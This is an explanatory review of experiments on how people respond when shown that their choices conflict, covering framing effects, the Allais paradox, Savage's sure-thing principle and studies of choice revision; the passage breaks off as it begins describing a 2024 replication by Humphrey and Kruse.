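# How people resolve their own inconsistent choices across frames when shown them

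## What counts as choosing inconsistently, and why show people the conflict

People sometimes give conflicting answers to the same question. A person may favour a public health programme after reading how many lives it saves, but oppose it after reading how many people die under it. Or she may accept a general principle of choice and then make two choices that cannot both satisfy it. Psychologists and economists have collected such conflicts since the 1950s, mostly to find out how people decide. In a smaller body of experiments, the experimenter shows people the conflict in their own answers, or explains it to them, and records which answer they then endorse.

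An inconsistency alone does not show what a person wants. She may decide that one of her answers was wrong, though she cannot tell which from the conflict alone, or that neither was. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that economists who favour "nudges" (policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any option) defend them as correcting what people would themselves call errors. That defence holds only if people who saw the conflict would agree that they had erred. The issue also bears on AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides, because each system can choose how to describe the question to the judge.

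### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) contains the best-known example of a choice that changes with its description. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and they chose between two programmes to fight it. They all read the same story, but it described the programmes to one group of 152 in terms of lives saved and to another group of 155 in terms of deaths.

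| Description | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people are saved (72% chose it) | B: one chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody (28%) |
| Lives lost | C: 400 people die (22%) | D: one chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same gamble. Yet a large majority took the sure programme in the first description, and a slightly larger majority took the gamble in the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians. Their explanation is that people tend to play safe when they see outcomes as gains and take risks when they see them as losses, and that the wording determines which they see.

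A frame is one of several descriptions of the same options and outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman used the term a little more broadly, for the chooser's own conception of the problem, which depends on both the wording and her habits and norms. Invariance is the principle that a choice should not depend on which of the equivalent descriptions the chooser reads.

No student saw both versions, so the percentages do not show that any particular student chose inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of students (72 minus 22) would have picked the sure programme in one frame and the gamble in the other.

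Tversky and Kahneman compared a person who sees both versions and notices that her choices conflict to a traveller who notices that the relative heights of two mountains seem to change as she moves. The traveller concludes that some of her impressions were wrong, even if she cannot tell which. Conflicting preferences are harder to resolve because, unlike a mountain's height, a preference has no true value to check it against. Tversky and Kahneman conjectured that people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame but would often be unsure how to achieve this. Their article reports no experiment in which anyone had to resolve conflicting answers to the disease problem.

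Tversky and Kahneman also tested a conflict that has an obvious resolution. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% chose the opposite pair. Combined, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the outcomes already combined, all of them chose the better pair. The disease problem allows no such calculation, so a person who sees both frames has no arithmetic reason to prefer one of her answers to the other.

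### The Allais choices

Other conflicts involve an axiom, a general principle that a theory of rational choice requires choices to satisfy. Most of the early experiments concerned the sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage built it into his theory of rational decision. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the purchase. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

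The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of problems in which many people break it. In the dollar sums that Savage used, the first problem, Situation 1, is a choice between:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

Situation 2 is a choice between:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing.
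- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 90% chance of nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because a chance at a very large fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of losing a large one. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because 10% and 11% feel nearly the same and Gamble 4's prize is five times as big. These two answers, safe in the first problem and risky in the second, are the Allais choices.

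To see what is wrong with them, on his view, Savage imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will win.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Each row has the same odds as the corresponding gamble in the list above, so these hundred-ticket lotteries are equivalent to the gambles Allais offered. In Situation 1, Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $500,000 if the winning ticket is anywhere from 12 to 100, so the choice between them makes no difference there. By the sure-thing principle, a person should therefore ignore those 89 tickets and decide based on the other eleven. Gamble 1 pays $500,000 on all eleven, while Gamble 2 pays nothing on one and $2,500,000 on the other ten.

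In Situation 2, both gambles pay nothing on the last 89 tickets, so those tickets again make no difference. On the other eleven, one gamble pays $500,000 on every ticket, and the other pays nothing on one ticket and $2,500,000 on ten. This is exactly the same choice as in Situation 1. A person who takes the $500,000 in Situation 1 and turns it down in Situation 2 has let her decision depend on the 89 tickets, even though within each situation they pay the same whichever gamble she picks.

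The conflict also appears in algebra, and the algebra does not need the tickets. Under expected utility theory a person assigns each outcome a number, its utility U, and picks the gamble with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.89 U($500,000) + 0.01 U($0),

and taking 0.89 U($500,000) from both sides leaves

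0.11 U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.90 U($0) > 0.11 U($500,000) + 0.89 U($0),

and taking 0.89 U($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0) > 0.11 U($500,000).

The two results contradict each other whatever utilities one assigns. Greater caution or a stronger love of money would not reconcile them, since either one only changes the utilities.

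### Independence

Much of the literature discusses the same conflict in terms of independence, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries. Under this principle, mixing two lotteries with the same third one should not change which of the two a person prefers. Mongin (2019) states it formally in *The Allais paradox*: for any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, a person weakly prefers p to q if and only if she weakly prefers αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

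The Allais choices break this rule too. Let L be a lottery that pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Gamble 1 can be written as an 11% chance of $500,000 plus an 89% chance of the same amount. Gamble 2 replaces the 11% chance of $500,000 with an 11% chance of L. Gambles 3 and 4 match Gambles 1 and 2, except that the 89% chance pays nothing. Under independence, the choice in both problems depends only on whether the person prefers $500,000 or L.

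Economists long treated the two principles as one, but Mongin stresses that they are not mathematically equivalent. The sure-thing principle concerns events, such as which ticket wins, while independence concerns probabilities alone. Applying independence here also requires treating a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as the same thing as a single lottery with the multiplied-out odds. Savage's ticket table settles the matter only for someone who thinks the arrangement of the tickets is irrelevant. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this assumption the reduction principle, which says that preferences between uncertain acts should depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes. Suppose Gamble 4 paid out on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Its odds would not change, but Gambles 3 and 4 would now agree only on tickets 12 to 90, and the sure-thing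 principle would no longer link Situation 2 to Situation 1.

These differences seldom matter to a participant who sees a table of tickets, but they affect what an experimenter can conclude when the participant refuses to change their choices, because the participant may be rejecting any of the assumptions.

### Savage and Allais in Paris

Savage himself made the Allais choices, which violated his own theory. The French national research centre (CNRS) held a conference on the theory of risk in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952, where Savage presented his axioms and Allais attacked them. During a lunch break, Allais put the two situations to him with hypothetical stakes. Allais's published version has prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, which *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) converts to about $285,000 and $1.4 million in the money of the time.

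Savage wrote in his book that he then laid the gambles out as tickets, set aside numbers 12 to 100, and asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and reversed the other, now preferring Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing he had "corrected an error," though he still felt the pull of his first answers.

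Savage granted that in an important sense a preference, being subjective, cannot be in error, and he tried to explain the sense in which it can with an example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made an error. The example closely resembles the Allais choices, but in both cases seeing the conflict doesn't settle which judgment to change. The man could have concluded instead that a radio is worth $93.85. In the ticket problem, Savage had to change one of his choices to satisfy the sure-thing principle, and his preference for the sure $500,000 determined which one. Someone more drawn to the larger prize could have followed the same reasoning and chosen Gambles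 2 and 4.

Allais saw nothing to correct in these choices. Mongin's study of the conference record shows that the dispute was about what a rational person should do, since nearly everyone there already agreed that real people depart from expected utility. Allais was not offering the choices as evidence that people reason poorly. He argued that a very prudent person has good reason to value certainty, which Gamble 1 offers and Gamble 2 does not. In Situation 2 nothing is certain, so the same person may sensibly go for the larger prize. He also denied that one can judge the chances in a lottery one at a time, because the meaning of eleven chances in a hundred of winning a fortune depends on whether the other 89 also bring a fortune or bring nothing.

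The second argument challenges the step in which Savage sets the 89 tickets aside. Savage argues that only one ticket will win, so what the others would have paid can neither help nor harm the holder. Allais argues that the person has to choose before the draw, when she holds the whole lottery and has to weigh all of it. Mongin thinks Allais's reasons are enough to defend the choices against the charge of irrationality, but not enough by themselves to show that a person who chooses Savage's way is irrational. Experimenters have since shown people both arguments and asked them to choose again. Philosophers still disagree about whether Savage's reversal corrected a mistake.

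### The same facts, or the same only under an axiom

People's answers to both the disease problem and the Allais choices can be called inconsistent, but for different reasons. Programme A and Programme C are the same programme, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Situations 1 and 2 are different problems, because 89 of the 100 tickets carry different prizes in one than in the other. They call for matching answers only if one accepts the sure-thing principle, so a person who rejects it can answer them differently without being inconsistent.

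Tversky and Kahneman built a set of three problems that contains both sorts of equivalence:

- Problem 5: a sure $30, or an 80% chance of $45.
- Problem 6: a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who get through receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and must say in advance which they want.
- Problem 7: a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45.

Problems 6 and 7 offer the same odds of the same prizes, since 80% of 25% is 20%, so answering them differently violates invariance. Problem 7 also offers the same prizes as Problem 5, but at a quarter of the odds. These are different gambles, and a person has to choose the same way in both only if she accepts independence. Tversky and Kahneman regarded the failure of invariance as more fundamental than the failure of independence.

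When a separate group answered each problem, with one participant in ten playing for real money, 78% took the $30 in Problem 5, 74% in Problem 6 and 42% in Problem 7. Another 205 people answered all three problems without payment, so their answers show conflicts within individuals. Of these, 156 gave the same answer to Problems 5 and 6, but only 101 did so for Problems 6 and 7, which differ only in how they are described. The most common pattern, with 65 people, was to take the $30 in the first two problems and the gamble in the last. Of the 205, 74 (36%) gave the same answer to all three.

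The line between the two sorts of equivalence is not perfectly sharp. To see that Problems 6 and 7 are the same, one has to multiply two probabilities and accept that a two-stage game is no different from a one-stage game, which is the assumption Mongin flagged in the case of independence. Still, the distinction affects how to interpret people's refusal to change inconsistent answers. If they refuse after seeing that two descriptions state the same facts, they are either confused or reacting to something in the wording that they think matters, whereas if they refuse after hearing about the sure-thing principle, they may disagree with it.

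### What people can do about a conflict

A person's initial choice is the one she makes before she sees any conflict. Reconciliation is the step at which she sees the conflict and may change a choice, drop a principle, or leave both alone. Her answer after this step is her reconciled answer. Experimenters hope it is closer than her initial choice was to her reflective preference, which is what she would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning.

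For someone who has made the Allais choices there are four possible responses.

| Response | Choices afterwards | The sure-thing principle |
|---|---|---|
| Change the choice in Situation 1 | Gambles 2 and 4 | Kept |
| Change the choice in Situation 2 | Gambles 1 and 3 | Kept |
| Reject the principle | Gambles 1 and 4 | Dropped |
| Keep the conflict | Gambles 1 and 4 | Kept |

Savage changed the choice in Situation 2, and Allais rejected the principle. The last two rows leave the same choices behind, so an experimenter who records only choices cannot tell a person who has thought the principle through and rejected it from one who still accepts it and has shrugged. To separate them, the experimenter has to ask about the principle as well. (Changing both choices would not help, since Gambles 2 and 3 break the principle in the opposite direction.)

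Savage wrote that anyone who still held preferences that conflicted with the principle after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle. He considered keeping both the preferences and the principle intolerable in a theory of how one ought to choose. He expected that people would rarely still hold such preferences after deliberating. When he caught himself preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he had no trouble reversing one of the three preferences.

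In the disease problem, rejecting the principle means claiming that how the outcomes are described should affect the choice. Few people would defend that as a general rule, but it can be defended in particular cases. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a frame can affect how an outcome feels when it happens, so losing a sum of money may hurt less when it is seen as the cost of a benefit than when it is seen as a plain loss.

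In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa uses reconciliation as a test of rationality. Behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The analysis may explain a principle or point out a conflict, but it may not add new facts, since anybody can regret a bet after seeing the result. By this test, choosing Gamble 4 was irrational for Savage but rational for Allais. Dietrich and colleagues describe the programme Gilboa draws from the test, which is to explain the classical theory to people and count the theory a success as a guide to choice if they then want to change what they did.

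Most of the experiments use the word "mistake" to mean a choice the person would not keep once she understood what it conflicts with, and the test fits that usage. An inconsistency is a relation between two or more choices, so an experimenter can establish it from the choices alone. To establish that a particular choice was a mistake, the experimenter also needs to know what the person does after she has understood the conflict.

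That last condition is hard to check. Mongin observes that people who repeat their first answer out of laziness could pass Gilboa's test as rational. A person who did not follow the explanation could pass it in the same way. A participant who hears that her answers conflict may also change one because she guesses that the experimenter wants her to. This is a demand effect, and it looks the same in the data as the correction of a mistake. To help estimate its size, the experimenter can offer people a control rule, which is the deliberate opposite of an axiom, and see how readily they go along with it. The experimenter can also invite people to revise choices that were consistent to begin with, a placebo reconsideration, and count how many change their answers.

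## What a second look does without any explanation

Some conflicts between people's answers are probably slips. A tired participant misreads a number or clicks on the wrong gamble, and would answer differently a minute later. To find out what an explanation adds, an experimenter first needs to know how much inconsistency goes away when people choose again or think for longer without being told of any conflict.

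### Answering the same questions again

The simplest method is to ask people the same questions over several rounds. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), John Hey examined whether departures from expected utility are errors that fade with repetition. Later experiments drew on Charles Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have consistent preferences but learn what they are only through thought and experience. These include van de Kuilen and Wakker's *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (2006) and Birnbaum and Schmidt's 2015 study of how thought alone affects violations of independence.

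Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) review these experiments in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They report that choices generally came closer to expected utility in later rounds, though in some cases only if participants experienced the outcomes of the gambles. At the end, choices usually still departed substantially from expected utility.

The condition about outcomes matters because someone who watches her gambles play out gets more than a second look. She already knew the odds, but a run of draws may give her a better feel for how rarely a 10% chance comes up, or she may still be upset about her last loss. Either could change her next choice. Gilboa's test of rationality rules out new information of this kind.

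People's choices often still conflict after many repetitions. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants made 75 decisions over 15 menus of lotteries. The analysis allowed for the possibility that a person who varied her answers to one menu might be indifferent between the lotteries. Over 70% of participants still reversed themselves at least once, choosing one lottery over another in one menu and making the opposite choice in a different menu.

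Some people may vary their answers because they want a bit of each option, which, like indifference, need not be a mistake. If the experimenter pays for one round drawn at random, a person who takes Gamble A in one round and Gamble B in the next gets a chance at both. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) study this preference by letting people choose mixtures of two lotteries, and they link it to how people's answers vary when a choice is repeated. Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two, so a strict preference for mixing conflicts with expected utility. But a person with this preference may not consider it an error, and repeating the question will not make it go away.

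### Revising the old answer

Breig and Feldman (2024), in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, largely avoided this problem by letting people change their earlier choices. The experimenter no longer pays for a choice once it is revised, so a person cannot get some of each gamble by revising. A wish to randomise is therefore a poor explanation for a revision.

*Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (2019) describes the design. Participants made each choice by picking a position on a slider that traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. For example, if the largest prize on a slider is $100 and the largest chance is 50%, a participant can choose a 40% chance of $20, a 25% chance of $50 or a 10% chance of $80. Both ends of the slider are worthless, since one offers a $0 prize and the other a 0% chance of winning.

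Participants completed 25 sliders in random order and then the same 25 in a new order, for a total of 50 choices. They could then revise 36 of these choices, and they saw a reminder of their earlier choice for only half of the 36. They revised some choices one at a time and others in pairs, with both answers to the same slider open at once.

Breig and Feldman measured consistency with a version of an index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. An invented participant with two sliders shows how the usual form of the index works.

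| | Slider 1 | Slider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest prize and largest chance | $100 and 50% | $50 and 100% |
| What she picks | 40% chance of $20 | 20% chance of $40 |
| What she could have picked | 30% chance of $40 | 60% chance of $20 |

On Slider 1 she chooses a 40% chance of $20 over a 30% chance of $40, so she must also prefer the 40% chance of $20 to a 20% chance of $40. On Slider 2 she chooses a 20% chance of $40 over a 60% chance of $20, so she must also prefer the 20% chance of $40 to a 40% chance of $20, which contradicts her first answer.

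Afriat's index measures how far the sliders must shrink before such contradictions disappear. Here, cutting the largest prize and the largest chance on both sliders by 20% is enough. Each slider would then just reach the gamble she picked on the other but offer nothing better than it, so this pair of choices scores 0.8. Choices with no contradictions score 1. Breig and Feldman used a stricter version, because theirs measures consistency with expected utility.

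By Benjamin and colleagues' account of the 2021 working paper, the average score rose from 0.676 before the revisions to 0.761 after them. (The journal article appeared three years later and may give slightly different figures.) The largest possible rise was from 0.676 to 1, so participants went about a quarter of the way:

(0.761 − 0.676) ÷ (1 − 0.676) = 0.085 ÷ 0.324 ≈ 26%.

Benjamin and colleagues think this probably understates the improvement, because participants could revise only some of their choices. Afriat's index in its usual form also depends on the worst contradiction in a person's answers, so a single careless choice she couldn't revise could keep her score low.

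However, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that her choices are closer to what she wants. Someone who got bored and left every slider at its midpoint would score a perfect 1, because a person who cared only about average winnings would make the same choices, since the midpoint gives the highest average.

A pilot with 33 people gives a little evidence that the revisions were more than that. Breig and Feldman estimated each person's utility function from the original choices and used it to judge the revised ones. Even by this standard, which ought to favour the originals, the revised choices came about one percentage point closer to the best available utility. When they estimated the function from the revised choices instead, the gain was 2.3 points. Both gains are small, but they suggest that people were getting slightly better at pursuing a goal they had from the start.

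In the pilot, people were also about 24 percentage points less likely to change a choice when the screen reminded them what they had chosen. Part of this gap must come from forgetting, since people who cannot remember where they left a slider will seldom put it back in exactly the same place. A change made without a reminder may therefore be a fresh answer from someone who does not know that she has changed anything.

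### Fast answers and slower ones

A second look also gives people more time. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) tracked people's choices second by second to see how extra time affects the attraction effect. This is the tendency to favour one option (the target) over another (the competitor) when the menu also contains a decoy that is plainly worse than the target. The decoy should make no difference, since nobody has any reason to choose it.

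Participants in Grenoble had a fixed budget to buy a fixed amount of petrol, and they kept whatever they did not spend. Each offer showed a quantity and a price but no price per litre. The decoy offered the same amount of petrol as the target at a higher price, so it was obviously worse. To compare the target with the competitor, participants had to work out the price per litre of each.

Participants had 20 seconds on each screen and could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer then drew one of those seconds at random, and the offer they had selected at that second counted. If they had selected nothing by then, the computer picked an offer at random. This gave them a reason to choose something quickly and improve on it later.

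In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's lead over the competitor, adjusted for price differences, rose to about 25 percentage points in the early seconds and fell to nearly zero by the end. Some of the fall came from the first choices of slower, more accurate participants, but most came from people changing their minds. On average they first clicked after four or five seconds and again at about nine. The pattern was already there on the first few screens, so people did not need practice to get past the bias.

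The second experiment had 198 participants, almost none of them students. The bias again rose and fell, but settled at about a third of its peak. Gaudeul and Crosetto suggest this may be because the second group was older and slightly less educated.

More time can also strengthen the attraction effect. When Pettibone (2012), whose experiment Gaudeul and Crosetto discuss, gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to choose, the effect grew with the time allowed. The two results are compatible if eight seconds is long enough to notice that the target beats the decoy but too short for most people to go back and check the competitor.

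The petrol experiments are limited evidence for two reasons. First, the payment rule rewarded hasty first clicks. A participant who clicked on the target in the third second may have meant only to avoid getting the decoy by default, and an answer like that is easier to give up than one she had settled on. Second, the task had a right answer. Participants who switched to the cheaper petrol were better off, which anyone can check by division. When the target and the competitor cost the same per litre, neither was the right answer, and the bias persisted. The Allais choices and the disease problem also have no right answer of this sort.

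### Writing down reasons first

Experimenters can also get people to think harder by asking them to write down their reasons before they choose. Benjamin and colleagues know of only two papers that tried this with risky choices. Miller and Fagley (1991) used a problem framed as either lives saved or lives lost, like the disease problem, and found that writing reasons eliminated the difference between the frames. Sieck and Yates (1997) ran three experiments, using the same problem and another that described a gamble in either one stage or two. Writing reasons reduced the framing effect in all three but never eliminated it.

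There are only four experiments, and neither pair analysed the reasons people wrote. A participant who wrote that 200 saved means 400 dead had recognised that the two frames were equivalent, but one who wrote that it is wrong to gamble with lives may just have settled on a principle that gives the same answer in both. The choice frequencies can't distinguish these cases.

Writing reasons can also make decisions worse. Benjamin and colleagues note that it helps with ordinary classroom mathematics but can hurt performance on problems that require sudden insight and on decisions that depend on feeling. Its effect on biases is also mixed. Gaudeul and Crosetto report that Simonson (1989) found a stronger attraction effect among people who had to justify their choices. This makes some sense, because being clearly better than the decoy is an easy reason to write down for choosing an option. If people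 choose what is easiest to defend, asking for reasons will weaken a bias only when the biased answer is hard to defend.

### Changing an answer without knowing about the conflict

No one in these experiments told participants that their answers conflicted. Whether their changes count as corrections depends on how we define a mistake. In their plan, Breig and Feldman call a decision a mistake if the person would later revise it when given the chance. By this definition, every revision, even one made on a whim, corrects a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, use a stricter definition, which requires the person to understand the conflict first. Under that definition, any revisions by someone who has never heard of the axiom don't count as corrections.

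An unchanged answer doesn't show that the person stands by it. In Breig and Feldman's experiment, about three quarters of the gap to full consistency remained after participants revised their choices. Some might have closed more of the gap if they had known about it, and others might have noticed the conflict and seen nothing wrong with it.

It is also hard to say whether the revised choices of gamble were better than the originals. Petrol choices can be judged by price per litre, but the main evidence that the gamble choices improved is that they fit expected utility more closely. That counts as improvement only if expected utility is the right standard, which Allais denied.

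Benjamin and colleagues more modestly suggest that the movement towards expected utility is plausibly a lower bound on how far people would endorse the axioms after more thorough deliberation. Their reason is that nobody in these experiments tried to convey that a choice had broken an axiom. They make an exception for written reasons, which can introduce errors of their own. The inference is reasonable if the changes come from people correcting their mistakes, because someone who understood the conflict would presumably correct at least as many. It is weaker for a principle that people might reject once they understood it. A participant could move towards the sure-thing principle by choosing more carefully, then hear Allais's case for valuing certainty and go back to her first answers.

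Saying nothing about the conflict leaves less room for demand effects. Participants may still take the invitation to revise as a hint that they should change something, and a placebo reconsideration measures this effect. In Breig and Feldman's experiment, when participants revised a pair of answers to the same slider with a reminder of both, they could see for themselves that they had answered one question in two ways.

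## Explaining the Allais choices and asking again

Some experimenters explain the conflict to participants instead of leaving them to notice it. In a typical experiment, people answer a version of Allais's two problems, read one or more arguments about how they should have answered, and then choose again or say which argument they accept. The argument for the sure-thing principle usually follows Savage's ticket table, and the argument against it follows Allais's defence of certainty.

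Savage had reason to expect his argument to persuade people. In 1952 he and the economist Milton Friedman wrote that people would not deliberately break a principle they found appealing on reflection, so anyone who did break it had made a mistake. Starmer (2005), in *Normative notions in descriptive dialogues*, objected that this assumes a link between what people approve of and what they do, and that Friedman and Savage had no evidence of one. One way to look for such a link is to ask people to choose again after they have read the case for the principle.

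### Executives and an interviewer

MacCrimmon made the first serious attempt in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968). He tested five principles of decision theory, including the sure-thing principle, on 38 business executives, and presented the gambles as simplified financial decisions.

After choosing, each executive read two written answers to the same problems. MacCrimmon attributed these answers to people in a similar experiment. One answer was to take the risky gamble in both problems, justified by the sure-thing principle. The other was to make the Allais choices, justified by the value of certainty. The executives wrote down which answer they preferred and why, and repeated the exercise with small variations. MacCrimmon then talked to each executive for about half an hour, checked that they had understood the problems, and asked them to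 weigh the arguments and revise their answers if they wished.

During these conversations the executives moved towards the sure-thing principle, but it is unclear how much of the shift was due to the principle itself. An interviewer who explains a principle to someone who has just rejected it can easily end up arguing for it, and an executive may give way out of politeness.

The materials may also have affected the result. MacCrimmon tied each outcome to a particular event, as Savage did with his tickets, which makes the shared outcomes easy to spot and set aside. People shown only the odds might have changed their choices less. Neither written answer matched Savage's own final choice, which was to play safe in both problems, so an executive who accepted the principle but still wanted the sure gain had no model answer to pick.

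Moskowitz (1974) replaced the interviewer with other participants. People chose, read arguments for both sides, discussed them freely with each other, and chose again. Moskowitz also varied how he displayed the gambles. After the discussion, people's choices were more consistent with expected utility, but a substantial share still made the Allais choices. Group discussion removes the pressure from an expert but adds pressure to agree with peers, and one confident speaker could sway several people at once.

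### Slovic and Tversky's two experiments

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom?*, used written arguments instead of conversation. In their first experiment, 29 people chose between hypothetical gambles described only by their odds. People who had followed the sure-thing principle then read Allais's argument against it, and people who had broken it read Savage's argument for it. Afterward, everyone chose again.

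In this last round, 17 of the 29 (59%) made the Allais choices, which was still the most common pattern. Economists and philosophers have cited the result for decades as a sign that people who understand the sure-thing principle need not accept it. But no money was at stake, and with a sample this small, the share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to about 75%.

Slovic and Tversky then ran a second experiment in which 39 other people read the arguments and rated each one on a numerical scale before choosing between the gambles. On the whole they rated Allais's argument higher, but their choices mostly followed Savage's principle.

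Slovic and Tversky could not explain why the two experiments disagreed. The order of events may have mattered, because people in the first experiment had already chosen when they read the opposing argument and may have been defending their choice, while those in the second had not yet chosen. People in the second experiment also saw both arguments, and rating them may have led them to compare the gambles more carefully. Neither difference explains why people would choose against the argument they had just rated higher. They may have found Allais's argument attractive in general but too weak to decide between these particular gambles.

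### Rating the rules

MacCrimmon and Larsson, in *Utility Theory* (1979), looked more closely at the gap between the reasons people approve of and the choices they make. Their 19 participants chose between gambles in many problems with varying prizes and odds. They then rated a long list of rules for choosing, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some rules stated axioms in plain language, while others contradicted them, such as a rule to prefer certainty in some circumstances.

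On average, participants gave the rules based on expected utility lower marks than the rule about certainty. But they gave nearly every rule high marks, averaging above 5 even for rules that contradict each other, so a high mark is weak evidence that a person would want to follow the rule.

The choices and the marks matched fairly well for one type of problem. These were pairs like Tversky and Kahneman's Problems 5 and 7, which offer the same prizes but at a fraction of the odds in the second problem. Three people followed expected utility throughout, and they gave its rules very slightly higher marks than the certainty rule. Twelve people clearly departed from it, and they gave the certainty rule much higher marks. (The remaining four were consistent only some of the time.)

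In Allais-type problems, participants' choices no longer matched the rules they preferred. Ten of the 19 participants chose as the sure-thing principle requires, yet on average these ten preferred the certainty rule to the principle. This resembles the result of Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, and it is a problem for inferring from people's choices that they accept an axiom. A person may satisfy the sure-thing principle because she likes big prizes and always takes the risky gamble, without having any view on whether shared outcomes should matter.

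MacCrimmon and Larsson reported averages for each group, which can hide what individuals did. Suppose six of the ten had given the certainty rule a 9 and the principle a 5, and the other four had done the reverse. The averages would be 7.4 for certainty and 6.6 for the principle, even though four people had chosen as they thought they should. MacCrimmon and Larsson also didn't ask for a second round of choices, so nobody could revise their choices to match the rules they had rated highly.

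They concluded that many careful and intelligent people break some of the axioms even after reflection. The data support this modest claim but do not show how many such people there are.

### Does understanding lead to acceptance?

An experimenter who explains an axiom and sees no change in a participant's choices can always say that the participant did not understand it. Slovic and Tversky discussed a way around this, which is to check whether people who understand the axiom better are more willing to accept it. They should be if the axiom is a sound guide to choice. If better understanding makes no difference, the axiom may be wrong for that problem.

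Stanovich and West turned this idea into a research method in *Discrepancies between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle* (1999). They gave people several well-known reasoning and choice problems, showed them arguments for and against the textbook answers, and then gave them the problems again. They also checked whether people who had higher cognitive ability, or who were more inclined to reflect, were more likely to give the textbook answer initially.

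The results for several problems fitted the idea that people depart from the textbook answer because they have not fully understood the task. The results for other problems did not fit this idea, most clearly for some problems about base rates (how common something is before considering the evidence in a particular case). For those problems, neither the arguments nor the differences between people clearly favoured the textbook answer.

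The differences between people are harder to interpret than the effect of the arguments. Able students may give the textbook answer because they see that it is right, because they learned it in a course, or because they are good at guessing which answer is expected. The comparison is also about who gives the textbook answer at first, and they may not be the same kind of people as those whom an argument persuades.

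Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubted that the method could settle disputes between rival theories of how people ought to choose, and saw little evidence that anyone had applied it successfully. The Allais results support his doubt. The executives in MacCrimmon's interviews moved towards the axiom as they discussed it, but most of Slovic and Tversky's first group still broke it after reading Savage's argument. If understanding leads to acceptance, one group understood something the other did not, but neither experiment shows which group that was.

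Eli took up the same problem in a doctoral thesis, *Essays in normative and descriptive decision theory* (2017). Eli observed that theorists who disagree about what is rational have no agreed method for testing their models, unlike theorists who want to describe behaviour, and aimed to provide one.

### Humphrey and Kruse's experiment

In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with a larger sample and real money. They recruited 147 people through the economics laboratory at the University of Osnabrück and ran the sessions online. Participants first made 30 choices between pairs of lotteries in random order, including a version of Allais's two problems. Each lottery appeared as a strip of tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and within each problem the two lotteries paid the same on tickets 26 to 100.

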